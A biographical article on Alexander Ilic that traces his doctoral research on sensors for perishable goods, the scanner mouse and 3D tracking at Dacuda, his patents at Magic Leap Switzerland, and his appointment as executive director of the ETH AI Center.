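# Alexander Ilic: from founding Dacuda to directing the ETH AI Center

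## Education and doctoral research on sensors for perishable goods

Alexander Ilic is a Swiss-German computer scientist and entrepreneur. Since October 2020 he has been executive director of the ETH AI Center, ETH Zurich's university-wide centre for artificial intelligence research. The centre opened with 29 professors from seven departments, but Ilic came from business. He had most recently headed the Swiss branch of the American headset maker Magic Leap, according to *New centre for AI research opens at ETH Zurich*, a notice from ELLIS, the European AI research network that the centre was joining.

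### Munich, Zurich and MIT

Ilic studied computer science and computational linguistics at TU Munich in Germany, then enrolled in a cross-disciplinary doctoral programme between ETH Zurich and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). *A New Grasp on Scanning*, a feature from about 2012 on Dacuda, the company he had co-founded, describes this path. RegHorizon's online profile, *Prof. Dr. Alexander Ilic*, adds that his Munich degree was a master's and that his ETH doctorate was in management, technology and economics.

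For the MIT part of the programme, Ilic spent a full year in the Entrepreneurship Lab at the Sloan School of Management, MIT's business school. DLD's *Alexander Ilic*, a conference biography, calls him a former "e-Lab fellow". He did not earn a degree there; RegHorizon and GESDA's *Alexander Ilic*, another short biography, both list a master's from Munich and a doctorate from Zurich but nothing from MIT. The dates of the year are less certain, but the 2012 feature puts it before his return to Switzerland and the start of Dacuda. Dacuda's founders met in an ETH entrepreneurship class in late 2007 and formally set up the company in early 2009.

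RegHorizon's promotional profile also says that he founded his first company at 21, while finishing his computer science studies "in record time". This may well be true, but the profile is the only source for it so far. It does not name the company. Its wording suggests that he founded it as a student in Munich, which would rule out Dacuda, since he started that company as a doctoral student in Zurich. The investor database Zonebourse lists no company of his before Dacuda in its entry *Alexander Ilic*, although such databases often miss small or short-lived firms. RegHorizon's profile is also inconsistent about his title. The heading calls him "Prof. Dr.", but the text lists him as a Privatdozent at the University of St. Gallen, a qualification that is not a professorship.

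Ilic did his research in Zurich with Elgar Fleisch, who held posts at both ETH Zurich and the University of St. Gallen and whose group worked on information management. Some of their joint work was published through the Auto-ID Labs, a worldwide network of university laboratories where RegHorizon lists Ilic as a director. The network's early interest was in radio-frequency identification (RFID), which uses small, cheap tags that can be read by radio without aiming a scanner at a barcode. Salinas, in a later dissertation at the University of Würzburg, traces the phrase "Internet of Things" to the same network, where Kevin Ashton used it as the title of a talk in 1999. An RFID tag with a thermometer attached can record a crate's temperature during transport as well as identify the crate, and Ilic's doctoral research was about how businesses could use that information.

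### What a temperature reading is worth

How quickly food spoils depends on its storage and transport. Temperature matters most because it drives the growth of microbes, but humidity and shocks in transit also contribute. The date on the package doesn't reflect these conditions. The producer prints it assuming that everyone down the line will keep the goods cold, so a pallet of yoghurt that stood on a warm loading dock for an afternoon carries the same date as one kept cold. Salinas, who reviewed the field some years after Ilic's work, still found that serious temperature deviations were common in refrigerated supply chains.

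Firms could measure temperature long before smart tags. Chart recorders draw a curve on paper that somebody has to read. Data loggers store the readings digitally but usually need a cable to transfer them. Colour-changing labels are cheap and show that a product has been too warm, but not when or where. A sensor combined with an RFID tag sends the product's identity and temperature history to a reader without manual work, so the information can arrive in time to affect a decision.

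The decision is often simply which pallet to send out next. Logistics researchers call a rule for this an issuing policy. The traditional policy is "first in, first out", which goes by date of arrival. Another is "first expired, first out", which goes by expiry date, so errors in that date can put pallets in the wrong order. With sensor data, a warehouse can rank its stock by each pallet's actual remaining shelf life.

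In his ETH doctoral thesis, *The value of sensor information for managing perishable goods*, Ilic (2010) expressed the value of a sensor reading in terms that a retailer can compare with a supplier's quotation. The value is the expected profit with the reading minus the expected profit without it, assuming that in both cases the manager makes the best choice his or her knowledge allows. Expected profit is the average over everything that might have happened to the goods, weighted by probability. It follows that a reading that changes no decision is worth nothing, however accurate it is, and that a free reading cannot have a negative value to a manager who acts alone, since he or she can ignore it.

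In an invented example, a shop has two pallets with the same printed date. One got warm in transit and has 2 days of shelf life left, while the other has 5. The shop sells one pallet every 2 days for CHF 1,000.

- If the warmed pallet goes on sale first, it sells out just in time on day 2. The other sells by day 4, a day before it would spoil, and the shop takes CHF 2,000.
- If the sound pallet goes first, the warmed one has spoiled by the time its turn comes, and the shop takes CHF 1,000.

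Without a reading, the manager can only guess. Half the time the guess loses a pallet, so the expected revenue is CHF 1,500. With the reading, it is CHF 2,000. The reading is worth CHF 500 before the cost of the sensors, so if equipping and reading the two pallets costs more than that, the shop does better by guessing. If both pallets had had 5 days left, either order would have worked and the reading would have been worth nothing.

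Staff in real shops check the produce themselves, for example by looking at the lettuce and pressing the peaches. Anything they can find out this way raises the profit without sensors and so lowers the value of having them. A study that compares sensors with a shop where nobody checks anything will therefore overstate that value. Suppose, still with invented numbers, that an experienced employee picks out the warmed pallet 8 times in 10. Expected takings without a sensor rise to CHF 1,800, and the sensor reading is then worth only CHF 200.

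*The Value of Sensor Information for the Management of Perishable Goods* (2008), a working paper from ETH's Information Management Group, addressed this objection with a computer simulation of goods moving to the shop floor and ageing according to the conditions they were kept in. The simulation compared established practice with decisions based on sensor data, and it accounted for people's ability to judge quality by sight and touch. Even so, using sensor data raised retailers' profits, made more efficient use of resources, improved the quality of the goods, and reduced the amount of spoiled stock on the sales floor.

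The profit result is the least surprising of these, because free information cannot hurt a manager who uses it well. A retailer needs to know whether the gain exceeds the cost of the sensors. The other results are more informative because they are not true by definition. A shop could in principle use better information to earn more while throwing away just as much food. Still, a simulation's results depend on its assumptions, and here they must depend heavily on how good the simulated staff are at spotting a bad pallet.

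Ilic probably contributed to the 2008 paper, although ETH's catalogue entry lists no authors, only the research groups of Fleisch and Volker Hoffmann. The paper's title is nearly identical to that of Ilic's thesis, and Ilic, Staake and Fleisch (2009) used the same method to study the same subject in *Simulation Study on the Effect of Sensor Information in Supply Chains*, a white paper for the Auto-ID Labs.

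Dada and Thiesse (2008), in *Sensor applications in the supply chain*, also built a simple simulation to see how a distributor's issuing policy affects the quality of goods at a retailer. They too saw promise in policies that use automatically collected data on expiry and quality. *Dynamic FEFO*, a University of Bremen research page on this kind of sorting, cites several studies with savings of 8% to 15% compared with warehouse planning by date of receipt.

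Other researchers have worked out when the information is most valuable. Salinas cites a 2006 study by Ferguson and Ketzenberg, which found that sharing the age of a supplier's products with a retailer is most beneficial when demand or remaining life varies a lot, when products are short-lived and when they are expensive. A 2014 study by Ketzenberg and colleagues, also in Salinas's review, found time and temperature data most valuable at an intermediate shelf life of 6.5 days. This is probably because, as in the pallet example, goods that keep for a long time will sell in any order, while goods about to spoil are often lost whatever the manager does.

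Researchers have since extended the idea from the warehouse to the product label. In *Establishing dynamic expiration dates for perishables*, Gaukler, Ketzenberg and Salin (2017) studied a retailer that sets a product's expiry date from its temperature history instead of accepting a fixed one.

### Profit against emissions

Growing, cooling and transporting food emits greenhouse gases even if nobody eats it, so spoilage wastes more than the purchase price. Ilic, Staake and Fleisch (2009) accounted for these emissions in *Using Sensor Information to Reduce the Carbon Footprint of Perishable Goods*, published in the peer-reviewed journal *IEEE Pervasive Computing*. The article's keywords include dairy products and shipping containers. Thorsten Staake, the second author, also worked at ETH Zurich.

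Ilic and two co-authors claimed that new uses of sensors can raise profits and cut emissions together. But the two aims sometimes call for different decisions. A retailer may keep the shelves full to avoid losing sales and accept that some stock will spoil, even though ordering less would cut emissions at the risk of occasional shortages. The researchers examined this trade-off with an abatement cost analysis, which measures the money given up for each unit of emissions avoided, usually a tonne of carbon dioxide or its equivalent in other gases.

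In an invented example, the most profitable way of using the sensors earns a retailer CHF 10,000 and causes 20 tonnes of emissions, while a more cautious way earns CHF 9,900 and causes 18 tonnes. The retailer gives up CHF 100 to avoid 2 tonnes, so the abatement cost is CHF 50 per tonne. If the retailer could avoid a tonne for CHF 30 by buying better refrigerators, it should spend the money there first. Abatement cost can also be negative, when a measure saves money and reduces emissions. The authors' claim implies a negative cost for the first step, from no sensors to sensors, provided that the gain covers the price of the equipment. The retailer gives up profit only if it wants to cut emissions further than the most profitable policy does.

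Ilic, Staake and Fleisch returned to the subject in a 2012 book chapter, *Using sensor-based measurement technology to reduce the environmental impact of perishable goods*, which lists fruit and vegetables in Switzerland among its subject headings and was reprinted in another collection in 2014. The chapter explains why losses build up where they do the most harm. Without sensors, a cooling fault early in the chain often goes unnoticed, and the damaged goods are discovered only at the end, after the firm has used energy to transport and chill them the whole way. Ilic and colleagues therefore studied two decisions that managers can make at the distribution stage, in the middle of the chain. They can remove goods that will not last before anyone pays to move them further, and they can send goods with little life left to places where they will sell soon. The study found that such decisions can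 reduce the environmental impact and even raise profits significantly.

Sensor readings can change more decisions when they arrive earlier. In the shop, a reading is useful only if the pallet still has some shelf life left. At the distribution centre, it is useful even if the pallet is past saving, because removing the pallet there saves the cost and emissions of the remaining journey.

All of this research was on sensors and retail management, not machine learning. The University of St. Gallen lists the thesis under business studies in its catalogue, and the keywords of the 2008 working paper include retailing, resource efficiency and supply chain management but no artificial intelligence terms.

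## Dacuda: the scanner mouse, 3D capture and the sale to Magic Leap

Dacuda wrote software that used a moving camera as a scanner, first for paper and later for solid objects and whole rooms. Ilic started the company with Michael Born, Erik Fonseka and Martin Zahnert, whom he had met in the ETH entrepreneurship class. According to *A New Grasp on Scanning*, they had little more than an idea for a computer mouse that could scan. They worked on it for about a year with their own money and built a wooden box, about as wide as a compact disc, with an ordinary webcam inside. The box was crude, but it proved that software could join the webcam's pictures in real time, and the four took it with them to look for funding.

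The Swiss Economic Forum's *dacuda AG* (2011), a short profile in German, gives the founding year as 2008 in the text but as 2009 in the company data beside it. The feature also gives 2009. The earlier year probably refers to the work on the prototype. The profile calls Dacuda an ETH spin-off, the university's label for companies that grow out of its research or its people. Dacuda had 12 employees in 2011, with Ilic as chief executive and Born as head of finance.

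The mouse was joint work. Justia's *Patents Assigned to Dacuda AG*, a page on a legal website, lists Zahnert, Fonseka and Ilic as inventors on every scanner-mouse patent, sometimes with Simon Meier or Andreas Breitenmoser. Born is not listed as an inventor on any of them.

### How the mouse assembled a page

A flatbed scanner moves its sensor along a fixed path over a still page, so the sensor's position on the page is always known. Moving a scanner by hand provides no such information. Makers of earlier handheld scanners dealt with this by limiting them to small items such as business cards, telling users to sweep in parallel strips, or accepting a blurred result.

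Dacuda's answer was image stitching, which joins overlapping pictures by finding and aligning the points they share. Zahnert, Fonseka, Ilic and Breitenmoser explained the method in *Automatic sizing of images acquired by a handheld scanner*, a patent they applied for in May 2010. Patents cover many possible designs, so the mouse sold in shops may have differed in its details.

The user holds down a thumb button and slides the mouse over the page. A camera on the underside takes about 60 pictures a second, each covering an area about 1.7 cm across at its narrowest. A hand moving at 30 cm per second travels half a centimetre between pictures, so each picture overlaps the previous one by about 70%. The pictures would stop overlapping only if the hand moved at about a metre per second.

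The software roughly estimates each new picture's position from the motion sensors that any optical mouse has. This estimate is too inaccurate to produce a clean image, but it narrows the search to a small area. The software then tries out positions and angles within that area until the new picture best matches the part it shares with the previous one. It displays each picture immediately, so the page appears as if the user were painting it, and any gaps are easy to see.

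Small errors add up, however. If each of 100 pictures is placed 0.02 mm too far to the right of the one before, the last is off by 2 mm, enough to break a line of small print. The software can detect this when the mouse returns to a part of the page it has already covered. It then has two positions for the latest picture, one from the chain of 100 steps and one from comparing the picture directly with its old neighbour. The simplest correction is to spread the 2 mm difference along the chain, moving picture 50 back by 1 mm and picture 100 by the full 2 mm. In the patent, all the pictures form a network linked by their measured distances, and the program adjusts the network to reduce the disagreements. It does this in the background while the rough version stays on the screen.

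A robot exploring a building has the same difficulty. It needs a map to work out where it is, but it can draw the map only if it has worked out where it was when it detected each wall. Roboticists call the solution simultaneous localisation and mapping, or SLAM, and Dacuda sold its technology under the name SLAM Scan.

The scan was at first just an image of the page. Text recognition software then identified the letters and the layout of any tables, so that the user could edit the text and tables in Word or Excel. The mouse could recognize text in more than 190 languages.

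Dacuda advertised the product as the world's first scanner mouse. It may have been the first to succeed commercially, but Dacuda's own patent cites earlier inventions, including a combined optical scanner and mouse from 1989 and a "scanning mouse" that Hewlett-Packard patented in 1999. The patent's claimed novelty is better stitching, which let people scan large pages quickly by moving the mouse freely by hand.

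### LG, the PocketScan and a new chief executive

Dacuda licensed its software to manufacturers instead of making the mice itself. Ilic went to California to find a manufacturer, and in November 2010 Dacuda became the first start-up to work from the San Francisco office of swissnex, a Swiss network that helps companies make contacts abroad. He recalled that on earlier trips he would have a week of meetings and then hear nothing for two months.

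Over eight months the company screened the 20 leading consumer electronics brands and received several offers. LG of South Korea was among the last it met. LG surveyed thousands of people about the product before signing, then won exclusive rights to launch it. Startupticker's *Dacuda AG*, a page of dated headlines from a Swiss start-up news service, dates the world premiere to September 2011. LG launched the mouse, which it called the LSM-100, in the United States in January 2012 at the Consumer Electronics Show (CES) in Las Vegas.

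The 2012 feature, a promotional text, reports that "several hundred thousand units" had shipped to more than 118 countries. It gives no source for the figure, which may include mice that shops had not yet sold. Even so, a licence with one of the world's largest electronics makers was a big success for a company with about a dozen employees.

Dacuda won a Swiss innovation prize in 2010, before the mouse was on sale, and the Swiss Economic Award for high tech and biotech in 2011. In 2012 it made the Red Herring Global 100, a list of promising start-ups, and in 2013 the research firm Gartner named it a "Cool Vendor".

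Ilic stepped down as chief executive well before the sale to Magic Leap. Peter Weigand, who had been on the executive board of the technology company TTTech, took over on 1 October 2012, according to Startupticker's *Peter Weigand appointed CEO of Dacuda AG*. Ilic became chief technology officer and remained president of the board.

Under Weigand, Dacuda found more customers among businesses. In 2013 Crealogix, a Swiss supplier of banking software, began offering a handier version of the mouse, and the telephone company Sunrise put Dacuda's scanners in its shops. The venture capital firm Wellington Partners invested in the company in March 2014.

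Three months later Dacuda turned to consumers again with the PocketScan, a small wireless scanner funded through the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. The campaign reached its goal in less than ten hours. Users moved the scanner over a page as they did with the mouse, but it sent the scan to a computer or tablet by Bluetooth. It could scan sheets up to A3, twice the size of ordinary office paper, and Dacuda expected it to sell for $149. Legal IT Insider's *Startup Corner* called it the world's first wireless scanner, while 3D Printing Industry later quoted the more modest claim that it was the smallest.

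### From flat pages to rooms

A mouse on a desk can slide in two directions and turn, so the software must work out three numbers for each picture. A handheld phone can also move up and down and tilt in two directions. That makes six numbers, three for position and three for orientation, which engineers call six degrees of freedom, or 6DoF.

Dacuda moved to phones and tablets in stages. In 2014 it worked with Intel on software that stitched photographs together as people took them. Startupticker's *Fruitful cooperation between Intel and Dacuda* describes one use, a group photo that included the photographer. By October 2015 Dacuda had software that turned phones into 3D scanners.

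A single photograph does not directly record how far away things are, but a moving camera can measure it. When the camera moves sideways, near objects shift further across the picture than distant ones. If the camera keeps pointing in the same direction, the distance to a point is

distance = focal length × camera movement ÷ shift in the picture,

with the focal length and the shift both in pixels. Suppose the focal length is 1,000 pixels and the camera moves 10 cm. A point that shifts by 100 pixels is 1 m away, and one that shifts by 50 pixels is 2 m away. At 10 m the shift is only 10 pixels, so a mistake of one pixel changes the answer by about 10%. The method therefore works best at close range, or with larger movements.

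The formula requires the camera's movement, which the software doesn't know. It has to find the movement and the distances together, by looking for the combination that best explains how all the points shifted. This is SLAM again, now in three dimensions. Other researchers had done it with a single camera. Newcombe and Davison (2010) first estimated the camera's position and a cloud of points, then used these to build a detailed surface. *MonoFusion*, by Pradeep, Rhemann and colleagues, likewise worked out the position of an ordinary webcam before estimating depth.

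Pictures alone still can't establish scale, because a doll's house filmed with small movements can look just like a real house filmed with large ones. A phone's motion sensors help determine the scale. In December 2016 Dacuda also added a small laser sensor that measures distance by timing reflected light, according to Tom's Hardware's *Dacuda Claims 3D Tracking Parity With Tango* (2016). Tango, Google's system for the same purpose, needed phones with special cameras and a projector.

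Dacuda wanted its software to run on ordinary phones, which have little computing power to spare. At the end of 2016, Fonseka and Ilic filed a patent application for one solution. In Fonseka and Ilic (2023), *Method and system for real-time 3D capture and live feedback*, the phone processes only some of its pictures at higher resolution. As the user walks around an object, the screen shows how reliable each part of the 3D model is. The user can then 3D print the model or use it as a character in a game.

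Scanning an object also produces a record of the camera's path, which is the part most useful to a headset. Most phone-based virtual reality headsets of 2016 tracked only the turning of the head, so the virtual world did not respond when the wearer stood up or took a step. Expensive systems could track these movements, but the best known of them relied on equipment outside the headset. Dacuda tracked them with one phone camera and the phone's motion sensors, while a prototype from Oculus, Facebook's headset company, used four cameras. Fonseka demonstrated Dacuda's system in a San Jose hotel lobby to a reporter, who described it in Tom's Hardware's *Mobile, Inside-Out Roomscale 6DoF Tracking With Any Decent Smartphone?*

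Augmented reality, which places computer images over the wearer's view of the real world, needs even better tracking. In a closed headset, a small error may go unnoticed because the whole scene moves together. In augmented reality, a virtual cup might stand on a real table, which makes any shift in the cup easy to see. An error of one degree in the direction of the head moves a cup three metres away by about 5 cm. Delay has a similar effect. Dacuda gave its software's delay as 5 milliseconds in a press release for CES 2017, which VRROOM's *Dacuda* reprinted. Someone walking at a metre per second covers 5 mm in that time, but the camera and screen add further delay.

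Davide Scaramuzza, a robotics researcher in Zurich, joined Dacuda's strategic advisory board in February 2015, according to the University of Zurich's *Davide Scaramuzza has been appointed to the Strategic Advisory Board of Dacuda*. EPFL's *Magic Leap buys Dacuda's 3D Division* mentions that his laboratory also ran four virtual reality projects with Dacuda's 3D division under the KTI, the Swiss federal innovation agency. Neither notice describes what the projects produced, so it is hard to tell how much of the tracking software came from his group.

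The tracking technology was still at an early commercial stage. UploadVR's *Dacuda's 3D Scanning Enables Room Scale Mobile VR Supporting SteamVR* repeated the company's figure of more than a million devices with SLAM Scan and took these to be phones that might soon offer such tracking. But the name also covered Dacuda's older scanning software, so the figure doesn't show how many people had the 3D version. The optics company Zeiss planned to use the tracking with its headset. MindMaze, a Swiss neurotechnology company, was to launch a product with it in the last quarter of 2016, according to Tom's Hardware (2016), but the press release for CES 2017 still described that product as expected.

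### What Magic Leap bought

Magic Leap, a Florida company, had raised more than $1 billion for augmented reality glasses but had not yet sold any. In February 2017 Dacuda announced on its blog that it was giving up 3D scanning, without naming a buyer. Tom's Hardware found the LinkedIn profiles of seven Dacuda employees who now worked for Magic Leap, including Zahnert, several software engineers and the head of finance. A source confirmed that they had moved as part of an acquisition. The Tom's Hardware report survives in VRROOM's *Magic Leap Acquires Dacuda 3D Scanning Assets*. Startupticker reported on 15 February that Ilic's own profile listed him as Magic Leap's general manager for Switzerland.

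Dacuda soon confirmed the buyer in a statement that 3D Printing Industry quoted. The statement also appears in *Magic Leap acquires 3D division of Dacuda* (21 February 2017), a notice from Venture Kick, a Swiss programme that had supported the company. The whole 3D team joined Magic Leap and formed its first European office, in Zurich, with Ilic in charge. Dacuda carried on under Weigand and Born and kept what it called its productivity business, including the scanner mouse and software for reading identity documents with a phone. Sunrise, Crealogix, the IT company Unisys and SITA, which supplies technology to airlines, remained customers.

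According to reports of the time, Magic Leap bought a division of Dacuda, and the rest of the company stayed in business. Many short biographies of Ilic say instead that Magic Leap acquired Dacuda. Tom's Hardware made the same mistake as early as August 2017, when it wrote that Magic Leap had "purchased Dacuda", although its own first report had specified "parts of it". In December 2016 the website had also reported that Zeiss was acquiring Dacuda, then corrected itself because Zeiss was only adopting the technology.

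Dacuda kept the scanner mouse but gave up at least one of its patents on it. According to Google's record for *Automatic sizing of images acquired by a handheld scanner*, Dacuda transferred this patent to ML Netherlands C.V. on 2 February 2017, about two weeks before news of the sale came out. It passed to Magic Leap, Inc. in 2022.

A second patent is even closer to the business that stayed behind. Ilic is the only inventor on *User feedback for real-time checking and improving quality of scanned image*, which Dacuda applied for in December 2014. ML Netherlands owned it by the time the European Patent Office granted it in 2019. The invention lets a phone scan a large document by taking many overlapping close-up pictures. The phone places features from each picture in a three-dimensional cloud of points, using its motion sensors for a first estimate, and then corrects the positions much as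 the mouse did. It can run text recognition to find parts of the page that were scanned too poorly to read, and tell the user to scan them again. It can also replace the user's finger in the image with the colour of the paper.

Dacuda's remaining customers wanted software for reading documents with a phone, yet this patent went to Magic Leap. Keeping such patents with the 3D team made technical sense, because the same alignment and correction methods work for both a sheet of paper and a room. Dacuda presumably kept a licence to use the patents, but neither company published the contract. The sale therefore included patents on ordinary document scanning as well as the 3D division's staff and business.

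Neither Dacuda's statement nor any of the news reports includes a price, so nobody outside the deal can tell how well the founders and investors did from it. Tom's Hardware noted at the time that it did not know the terms.

In March 2017, weeks after Dacuda named Born as one of its two leaders, he founded PXL Vision with three former Dacuda colleagues, including Karim Nemr, who had been head of sales. They announced the company in August, with Born as chief executive, according to Venture Kick's *Former Dacuda team founds new Computer Vision company PXL Vision AG* (2017).

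Tom's Hardware's *Former Dacuda Employees Form Computer Vision Company, PXL Vision AG* presented this as a failure by Magic Leap to retain talent. That is misleading for Born, at least, because he was staying at Dacuda according to the February statement. PXL Vision's first products were also close to the business that Dacuda had kept. They included software that telephone companies, banks and airlines could use to read identity documents with a phone and check customers' faces against them. But PXL Vision also offered 6DoF tracking for phone-based headsets, so two groups of former Dacuda employees were now working on the technology that Magic Leap had bought.

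## From Magic Leap Switzerland to the ETH AI Center, 2017 to 2020

Ilic ran Magic Leap's Swiss operation from February 2017 to August 2020. According to GESDA, he built up two research centres, one in Zurich for computer vision and deep learning (training large neural networks on examples) and one in Lausanne for photonics (the engineering of light).

An augmented reality headset has to track the wearer's head, which was the speciality of the former Dacuda team in Zurich. It also has to display virtual objects without blocking the wearer's view of the room. Magic Leap did this with a small projector that shone into a transparent eyepiece, which guided the light to the eye.

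Magic Leap announced the Lausanne centre soon after releasing its first headset, the Magic Leap One. Critics had complained that the headset was bulky and that its virtual images filled only a small part of the wearer's view, and better optics could help with both. Next Reality's *Magic Leap Expands to Switzerland with New Optics Center* reports that Lausanne joined five American sites working on the problem. It quotes the company's head of hardware engineering but does not mention Ilic, so only his own biographies credit him with the Lausanne centre. That credit is plausible, since he headed the company's Swiss branch.

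In EPFL's *Achieving razor-sharp vision in the metaverse*, from November 2021, the head of the headset display company Creal recalled hiring engineers when Magic Leap closed its Lausanne centre, on the EPFL campus. He did not date the closure, so it could have come before or after Ilic left. The Zurich office stayed open longer. *Engineering Manager, Computer Vision Data and Ground Truth Tools*, an undated Magic Leap notice for a post there, mentions more than a decade of work on augmented reality. Magic Leap was founded in 2011, so the notice probably dates from after Ilic's time.

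### Radar and event cameras

The patents from these years describe Ilic's work in more detail than the biographies do. Magic Leap first filed for one of them, *Radar head pose localization*, in May 2018. Patent Leaderboard, a website that lists patents by inventor, names Ilic, his Dacuda co-founder Martin Zahnert and Koon Keong Shee as the patent's inventors.

The invention corrects a weakness of motion sensors. A headset's sensor measures acceleration, from which software calculates speed and then position. Any error in the acceleration therefore grows quickly. If the error is constant,

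position error = ½ × acceleration error × time².

An acceleration error of 0.01 metres per second squared moves the calculated position by 5 mm after one second, but by 50 cm after ten. Engineers call this drift, and it would make a virtual cup appear to the wearer to slide off its table.

The patent proposes putting three small radar units on the headset's frame. Each covers an angle of about 30 degrees and distances from 10 cm to 4 m. The units send out radio waves and time the reflections. The round trip to a wall 3 m away takes about 20 nanoseconds. The software uses these times to map the surrounding surfaces and pick out distinctive features, or "fingerprints". It stores these with the motion sensor's reading, then repeats the process a moment later and compares the two results.

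Suppose the wearer sits still, facing a wall 2 m away. If the motion sensor reports a movement of 5 cm towards the wall but the radar still measures 2 m, the 5 cm must be drift. The software then adjusts the filter that processes the motion sensor's readings, so later readings improve too. Dacuda's scanner mouse had used the same principle to correct accumulated errors when it returned to a part of the page it had already scanned.

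The patent's headset also uses a camera to track its position by SLAM. Adding radar helps because it works in the dark and, in this design, at distances under a metre, which are too close for the camera.

Ilic and Zahnert also worked on the camera itself. An ordinary camera sends complete pictures at fixed intervals, whether or not anything has moved. At 60 pictures a second, a hand moving at a metre per second travels 1.7 cm between pictures. A faster camera would shorten the gap, but processing the extra pictures would drain a small battery.

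In an event-based camera, a pixel sends a signal only when the light falling on it changes by more than a set amount. A still scene produces almost no data, and a moving object shows up almost at once. But a headset is rarely still, and when the wearer turns, the edges of everything in view move across the sensor and trigger a great many pixels together. Changes in light are also a poor basis for recognising objects.

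Magic Leap's *Event-based camera with high-resolution frame output* (2021) combines the two kinds of camera in one sensor of more than a megapixel. The sensor sends complete pictures at a low rate. Software uses them to find an object, such as the wearer's hand, and then turns on the change signals only in a region around it. In one version, this region covers no more than a fifth of the sensor. As the hand or the head moves, the software predicts where the object will appear next and moves the region there.

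As a hypothetical example, a one-megapixel camera taking 60 pictures a second produces 60 million readings a second. The new sensor takes only 10 complete pictures a second, which makes 10 million readings, and checks a region of 200,000 pixels for changes. If 5% of those pixels respond in each millisecond, they add another 10 million readings a second. The new sensor then produces a third as many readings as the ordinary camera, but provides data on the hand every millisecond instead of every 17.

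The US patent office granted the event camera patent in November 2023, more than three years after Ilic had left, but IP Author's *Lightweight and low power cross reality device with high temporal resolution* dates the first filing for a companion patent, also by Ilic and Zahnert, to 7 February 2019. Erik Fonseka, another Dacuda founder, joined them on a version for infrared light, described in *Event-based IR camera* (Fonseka, Ilic and Zahnert, 2022). Three of Dacuda's four founders were still inventing together at Magic Leap.

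Patent Leaderboard's *Issued Patents All Time* lists 39 US patents that name Ilic, including some on Dacuda's scanning work. They cover fewer than 39 inventions, because a company can obtain several patents on one idea; at least two cover the event camera. A patent only has to describe a device, so Magic Leap may never have built the radar or the event camera into a headset.

### Magic Leap's troubles in 2020

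Magic Leap had raised more than $2 billion, but few people bought its $2,300 headset. The company explored deals that could have valued it at more than $10 billion, but these efforts faltered when the coronavirus pandemic hit the world economy. In April 2020 it decided to cut about 1,000 jobs, half of its workforce, as Hammond (2020) reported in *Once hot startup Magic Leap lays off half its workers*. It also decided to wind down its consumer business and focus on business customers in fields such as health care and industry.

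A month later, Magic Leap secured another $350 million and withdrew a notice of possible layoffs among the remaining staff, according to GamesIndustry.biz's *Magic Leap raises $350m after mass layoffs*. Its founder, Rony Abovitz, announced in May that he would step down as chief executive. In July the company named Peggy Johnson of Microsoft as his successor. Her starting date was in August, according to Bellstrom (2020) in *Microsoft's Peggy Johnson claims a spot on the tech industry's glass cliff*.

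Ilic left in August 2020. Neither his biographies nor the announcement of his next post gives a reason.

### Research at St. Gallen and the title of professor

Ilic had stayed involved in university research through the Auto-ID Lab that ETH Zurich and the University of St. Gallen run together. The lab is the Swiss member of the network in which he had done his doctoral research. In 2012, while still at Dacuda, he co-wrote a conference paper on how well the scanner mouse worked. The following year he was first author of the network's annual report, Ilic, Harrison and Bhattacharya (2013), *Auto-ID Labs Annual Report 2012*.

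Ilic continued to publish papers while he was at Magic Leap. His entry in dblp, an online bibliography of computer science, lists 18 publications from 2017 to 2020, though some of the earliest must reflect work he had done before joining the company. Most of the 18 are about shopping, food and personal finance, and none of the titles mentions headsets.

One of the lab's projects was an app that made credit card payments more noticeable, since people easily lose track of what they spend by card. It helped users cut their card spending by 13%, according to *Auto-ID Labs Research Projects* (2019), a report from GS1, the organisation that manages barcode standards. Another was a self-checkout app, which customers used for more than 1,000 purchases in a field study, according to GS1's *Auto-ID Labs Research Projects* (2018). The lab's partner Valora, a convenience store company, opened shops without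 tills in April 2019, where customers scanned a code to enter and then scanned the products with their phones. GS1's reports do not name the researchers, but Ilic co-wrote papers on both subjects, including one on card payments with Johannes Huebner and Elgar Fleisch in 2020.

His exact position at the lab is less clear. The University of St. Gallen's own project page, *Auto-ID Lab*, describes him as the assistant director who ran the Swiss lab, while Fleisch co-chaired the worldwide network with Sanjay Sarma of MIT. This description is preferable to RegHorizon's "director" because it is more precise.

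The same page gives his title as "Ass. Prof.", or assistant professor. The text is undated, but the project ran from 2003 to 2016, so he probably held this post before he joined Magic Leap. That post could explain the "Prof. Dr." in the heading of RegHorizon's profile.

Ilic's later title, Privatdozent, comes from the habilitation. The University of St. Gallen's *Habilitationsordnung* (2017), its rules for the procedure, defines this as recognition of a special ability in research and teaching in a particular field. The habilitation brings the right to teach that field independently, but not a professorship. GESDA states that Ilic completed his at St. Gallen and calls him "PD Dr.", while the announcement of his ETH post uses only "Dr". The correct title for his time at the ETH AI Center is therefore "Privatdozent", not "Prof."

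None of these sources gives the date or subject of the habilitation. The plain "Dr" used in October 2020 is only weak evidence that he completed it later, because press offices often leave out "PD".

### The opening of the ETH AI Center

ETH Zurich announced the new centre and its executive director on 20 October 2020. The announcement, which ELLIS also published, begins with a medical example to show why the university wanted the centre. About 60% of newborn babies show signs of jaundice, and in about a tenth of these the disease becomes critical. Treatment with light is simple, but many families have already gone home by the time symptoms appear. Researchers at ETH had developed an app that could predict the disease 48 hours in advance from four indicators. The work required both AI researchers and doctors, who had to learn how the other group thought. The centre was meant to make such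 collaborations easier.

It had three kinds of members:

- The core members were the 29 professors from seven departments. They specialised in basic subjects such as machine learning, perception and the understanding of human language.
- Associate members could come from any ETH department, from other institutions or from companies, and would take part in joint research projects.
- The fellows were young researchers whom the centre recruited from around the world and paid a scholarship. The core members supervised them.

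The centre also planned to incubate AI start-ups and to open a laboratory for joint projects with researchers from abroad. Membership of ELLIS would connect it with other leading AI groups in Europe.

Andreas Krause, a professor at ETH's Institute for Machine Learning, chaired the centre. Ilic was its executive director and was not one of the 29 professors. The announcement does not describe how the two divided the work.

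Krause explained the choice of Ilic by calling him a "renowned AI expert" and a successful AI entrepreneur who knew the academic world and had a strong network in the field. Ilic's record supports the remarks about business and the university. He had co-founded a company and sold part of it, and GESDA mentions two "Entrepreneur of the Year" awards, from the University of St. Gallen in 2011 and the accounting firm EY in 2012. He had also published research throughout. "AI expert" fits his work on computer vision better than his academic papers, which were mostly about retail and consumer behaviour. His business experience was probably at least as useful to a centre that wanted to work with companies and help start new ones.

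### Executive director and "co-founder"

Krause was delighted that Ilic had "agreed to take on this role", which suggests that Ilic was recruited to an existing project. The dates also suggest this. Ilic left Magic Leap in August, and by 20 October the centre had 29 professors and had moved into its first rooms. ETH must have started planning it well before then, although Ilic could have been involved while he was still at Magic Leap.

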